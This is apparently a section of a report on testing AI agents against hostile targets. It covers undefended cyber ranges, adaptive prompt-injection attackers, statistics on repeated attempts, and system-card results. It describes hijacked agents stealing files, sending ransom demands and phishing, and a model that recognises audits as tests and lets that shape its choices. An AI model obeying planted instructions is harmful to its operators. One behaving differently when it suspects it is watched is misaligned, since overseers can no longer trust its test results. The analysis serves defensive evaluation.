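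## Testing agents against an object that resists

Only a test can show whether training has made an agent harder to deceive, and most tests of an agent's skill use a target that has no defenses. A practice server gives accurate replies. If an attack works, the reply shows it, and a page that looks like a login page is one. Nobody blocks the agent after its fiftieth wrong password. Such a test measures how well the agent reasons from true evidence when mistakes and noise have no consequences. A defended server may give the agent false evidence and respond to its mistakes and noise. It may also attack the agent, so a test on an undefended server doesn't show what the operator could lose.

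ATOBench provides the clearest measure of the difference. It tested agents on the same web shop with honest replies and with altered ones. One deception reduced success to zero and another barely affected it, so a buyer can't correct a score from a passive test by subtracting a fixed amount. The ranking of agents can also change. In Tracebit's trial of refusal triggers, Claude Opus 4.8 took full control of the clean account more often than GLM 5.2. With a trigger in place, Opus 4.8 never did, while GLM 5.2 still did occasionally.

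### Cyber ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking skill partly in *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an agent has to chain many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, the second model to do so, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The institute says its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

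That choice is reasonable for the institute, which wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because a test that overstates a model's ability errs on the side of caution. Such a test is less useful for estimating how often an agent would get into a network that people are watching.

Passive ranges are also becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute believes the latest models are beginning to exceed the limits of its current cyber tests. Adding defenders would be one way to make the ranges hard again.

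Developers mostly test hacking skill and resistance to manipulation separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests of that model, covers the two in different chapters. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still fail when the server it is attacking also sends it false information. OpenAI put a honeypot into a set of difficult hacking problems for GPT-6 Astra, but only to test whether the model would attack a target without permission.

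Targets that resist appear mainly in the research experiments described earlier, and their effects vary widely. Roh and colleagues' decoys stopped most of Opus 4.8's attacks, while AgentTrap's honeypot stopped only a few. In both cases, the defence's designers also ran the test.

### Attacks written for the agent under test

CAISI measured how much testing with a fixed set of attacks can miss. It used AgentDojo, where an agent does office work, books travel, handles messages or manages a bank account, and encounters planted instructions while doing these tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

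CAISI then worked with attackers from the UK institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about where the agent will work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case against published defences. Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules) had passed fixed tests but failed when attackers adapted to them. The attacker has the advantage because the defender has to commit first. A malware author who tries a file on a popular scanner before releasing it has the same advantage.

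The gap is even larger in Anthropic's card. Gray Swan trained two automated attackers to plant instructions in coding tasks, and trained the second for longer and on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, on the same 40 scenarios.

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Attempts that succeeded, earlier attacker | Attempts that succeeded, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
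| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

The models were the same in both columns, but Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. A success rate therefore depends on the attacker at least as much as on the model.

Even the earlier attacker was only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained it against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker trained on the new models might have done better. Both attackers also practised on the scenarios in the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they want to fool. That is fair for a stranger who plants text in an email, but the owner of a hostile server can often guess what a testing agent will try and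 arrange the server around it.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, by the formula used earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The formula assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next, which is rarely true of real attempts on an agent. The next table applies the formula to the average success rate in five published tests and compares the prediction with the actual result. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for the newer Claude models come from Anthropic's card.

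| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Sonnet 5, coding, earlier attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 7 of 40 scenarios |
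| Opus 5, collected attacks | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |

The formula overestimates success every time, and for Opus 4.6 by a wide margin, since eight independent attempts at 17.8% would have been enough to reach 79%. The likely reason is that success rates vary between scenarios. When they do, putting the average into the formula exaggerates the effect of repetition. For example, an attack that always works in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine succeeds in 10% of single attempts. After 100 attempts in each scenario, it has still broken only one in ten, although the formula predicts nearly all of them. Testers should therefore report how many scenarios the attacker broke at least once, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.

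An attacker who learns between attempts is more likely to succeed than if the success rate stayed constant. Suppose each of the first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker then finds an approach that works 5% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is almost 99%, compared with 63% if the rate had remained 1%.

Failures can also be linked across operators. If 1,000 companies screen software packages with the same model, a text that fools it at one company may fool it at most of the others on the same day. The average number of victims could be the same as with 1,000 unrelated scanners, but a company that relied on others to detect the attack first would get no warning.

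Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also increase the chance of detection. This protects an agent that reads email more than one that analyses malware, because a malware author can practise unobserved.

### Clean versions and harmless controls

A tester needs to run the agent on the same object without the adversary's text to find out what that text changed. LogJack, for example, could show that Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack only because it also tested the model on harmless logs.

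Planted text makes an object longer and stranger, so comparing it with a clean version can't fully isolate the effect of the attack. Harmless controls, such as those Santos-Grueiro used in RARE-Bench, show whether the extra material alone would have distracted the agent.

Real malware and bargaining partners don't come with a non-adversarial version for comparison. A tester can instead build an object whose true nature is known, or keep the game fixed and change the opponent, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared an ordinary opponent with one improved using its own profits. The test also needs harmless files or honest bargaining partners, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by calling every file malicious or refusing every deal.

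### Separate harms, and the work that gets done

CAISI's 57% is an average over five things a hijacked agent might do. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the worst was sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and emailing the user a ransom demand. The other three were running a malicious program, passing on a login code and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day.

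Of these tasks, stealing data in bulk rarely worked but would have done serious damage, while running the malicious program often worked and could have enabled further attacks. AgentDojo did not originally include bulk data theft, phishing or running malicious programs, so CAISI added them.

Most injection tests count only the forbidden actions an agent takes. When the object is adversarial, tests should also record whether the agent reaches a false conclusion, wastes its budget or stops working. A defence against one of these four failures can make another more likely.

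Such a count can hide large differences in how models respond. In attack tests by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety score, but Fable 5 returned an empty answer in 61% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1%. Opus 4.8 usually named the suspicious instruction and explained why it wouldn't follow it. That explanation is a useful finding for someone who wants to know what a suspicious file does, whereas an empty answer gives the malware's author what they wanted.

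A sound test therefore measures, in the same run, whether the agent completes the operator's task and whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic tested how often Fable 5.1's underlying model helped with permitted security requests, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. It ran 61 requests ten times each, and the model helped 98.4% of the time. But the test did not include the extra safeguards that customers encounter, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

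### What the 2026 system cards measured

Both leading American developers now publish injection results. The table gives the main ones from August to October 2026.

| Model | Attack | Attacker's success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Collected attacks, up to 15 attempts | 1.0% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1 | Controlling a screen, trained attacker | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
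| Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text in emails, pages, files and tool results | 3.77% of attempts | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | Text in outside content | 2.87% | – |

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which stresses that the figure is not the probability of a breach in use. The last row uses a result from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that result as 97.13% resistance. Cross also reports 99.99% resistance against users who try to override the developer's rules, but this has little to do with adversarial objects because the user in that case is the operator.

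Fable 5.1's 1.0% result comes from 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan collected in public competitions and grouped into 37 scenarios. The best result for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. These are the most reassuring figures in the cards, but the attacks are a fixed collection. Against the stronger trained attacker, Fable 5.1 failed in more than half of attempts.

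Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in that coding test was answered by an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes along requests that it flags as possible misuse for hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the software had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Requests from penetration testers and malware analysts often look like hacking too, so Opus 4.8 may do much of their work.

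Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. Opus 5 had scored 90.93% in the hardest coding test, so a similar result there would not be reassuring. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

In all these tests, the adversary is an outsider who plants an instruction in material that the agent reads for some other purpose. The attacks Gray Swan collected aim to steal data, delete files, damage systems and trigger unwanted payments. An agent that believed a forged log entry, called a malicious file harmless or overpaid for coffee beans would still have passed, because it followed no injected instruction. The cards therefore give good evidence about how agents handle injected commands, which hostile objects sometimes use, but almost none about how they handle false evidence.

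### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Several figures from earlier sections look like measurements of the same weakness.

| Case | What the researchers counted | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity in malware, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malicious files that the model then called benign | 30 of 35 (86%) | Files the model missed from the start |
| AgentTrap's honeypot | Runs in which the agent gave up its access key | 9 of 48 (19%) | Whether the agent reached the real target |
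| Audit of penetration-testing agents | Runs in which the agent ran the attacker's program | 176 of 180 (98%) | How much damage the program could then do |
| Tracebit's refusal triggers | Runs in which the intruder gained full control | 57% without, 5% with | Smaller attacks that succeeded |
| Profit-trained opponent, GPT-OSS-120B | The agent's average surplus | −25 | How a harder bargainer than the agent would have done |

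The 35 files were ones that Gemini had already judged correctly, so the test could only record verdicts getting worse. All nine keys came from two of the eight agents, so the 19% average depends largely on which agents the researchers chose and doesn't describe any individual agent. The results therefore don't show that malware analysts are four or five times as easy to fool as intruders.

In the negotiation test, GPT-OSS-120B appears to have lost 25 points out of 100 in every game. This result isn't a rate, and converting it to one doesn't help, because it could be a failure rate of 100% or a loss of 25%, depending on what one counts.

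Percentage reductions are also confusing without the starting rate. SecurityWeek reports that deceptive prompts and decoys cut agents' attack success by up to 91% in tests. Tracebit's fall from 57% to 5% is a 91% reduction, but so is a fall from 11% to 1%, where the intruder nearly always failed even without the defences.

An operator needs to know the expected loss, which is the number of hostile objects the agent will meet, times the share that succeed, times the cost of each success. An agent that overpays by $2 in half of 1,000 purchases costs its operator $1,000. An agent that leaks the key to a client's network in one test in 1,000 could cost far more, even though attacks on it succeed 500 times less often. Published studies measure only the share of attacks that succeed, and only for the adversary used in the study.

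### Small samples, invented targets and interested testers

GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% (95% interval). No attack in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on, in 1,100 attempts. But those were ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and attempts at one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Opus 5's five successes in 2,800 attempts at controlling a screen, for example, all came from one scenario. If each scenario in the browser test counts as one observation, the true share that an attacker could break might still be nearly 3%, even if the scenarios were typical of real use.

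Nearly all the objects in these tests are artificial. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government account of trying frontier models in its own cyber defence, says that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Artificial objects have a major advantage, though, because the tester knows the right answer, whereas with real malware or a real supplier, nobody may ever find out that the agent was wrong.

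A model may also notice that an environment is artificial. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Those audits looked for misconduct by the model, but the problem also applies to tests with hostile objects, where suspecting a test can make an agent harder or easier to fool. The agent may distrust a decoy it would have believed in real use. In the bargaining games, opponents won absurd deals partly by claiming that the game was a test. When OpenAI reported Astra's alignment results in September, it cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability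 across settings.

Simple errors matter too. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed bugs in its standard scenarios. Gray Swan found that in tests for earlier Anthropic cards, Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning.

Companies that sell decoys or scanners gain when undefended agents look weak, while model developers gain when their own models look strong. Anthropic's 56.87% and 90.93% are therefore more persuasive, since the company published them about its own products. Its comparison with competitors deserves more caution. Anthropic reports the benchmark only for models that the competitions hadn't targeted, since attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target. This avoids an unfair disadvantage for the targeted models, but every model in the comparison faced attacks written for other models.
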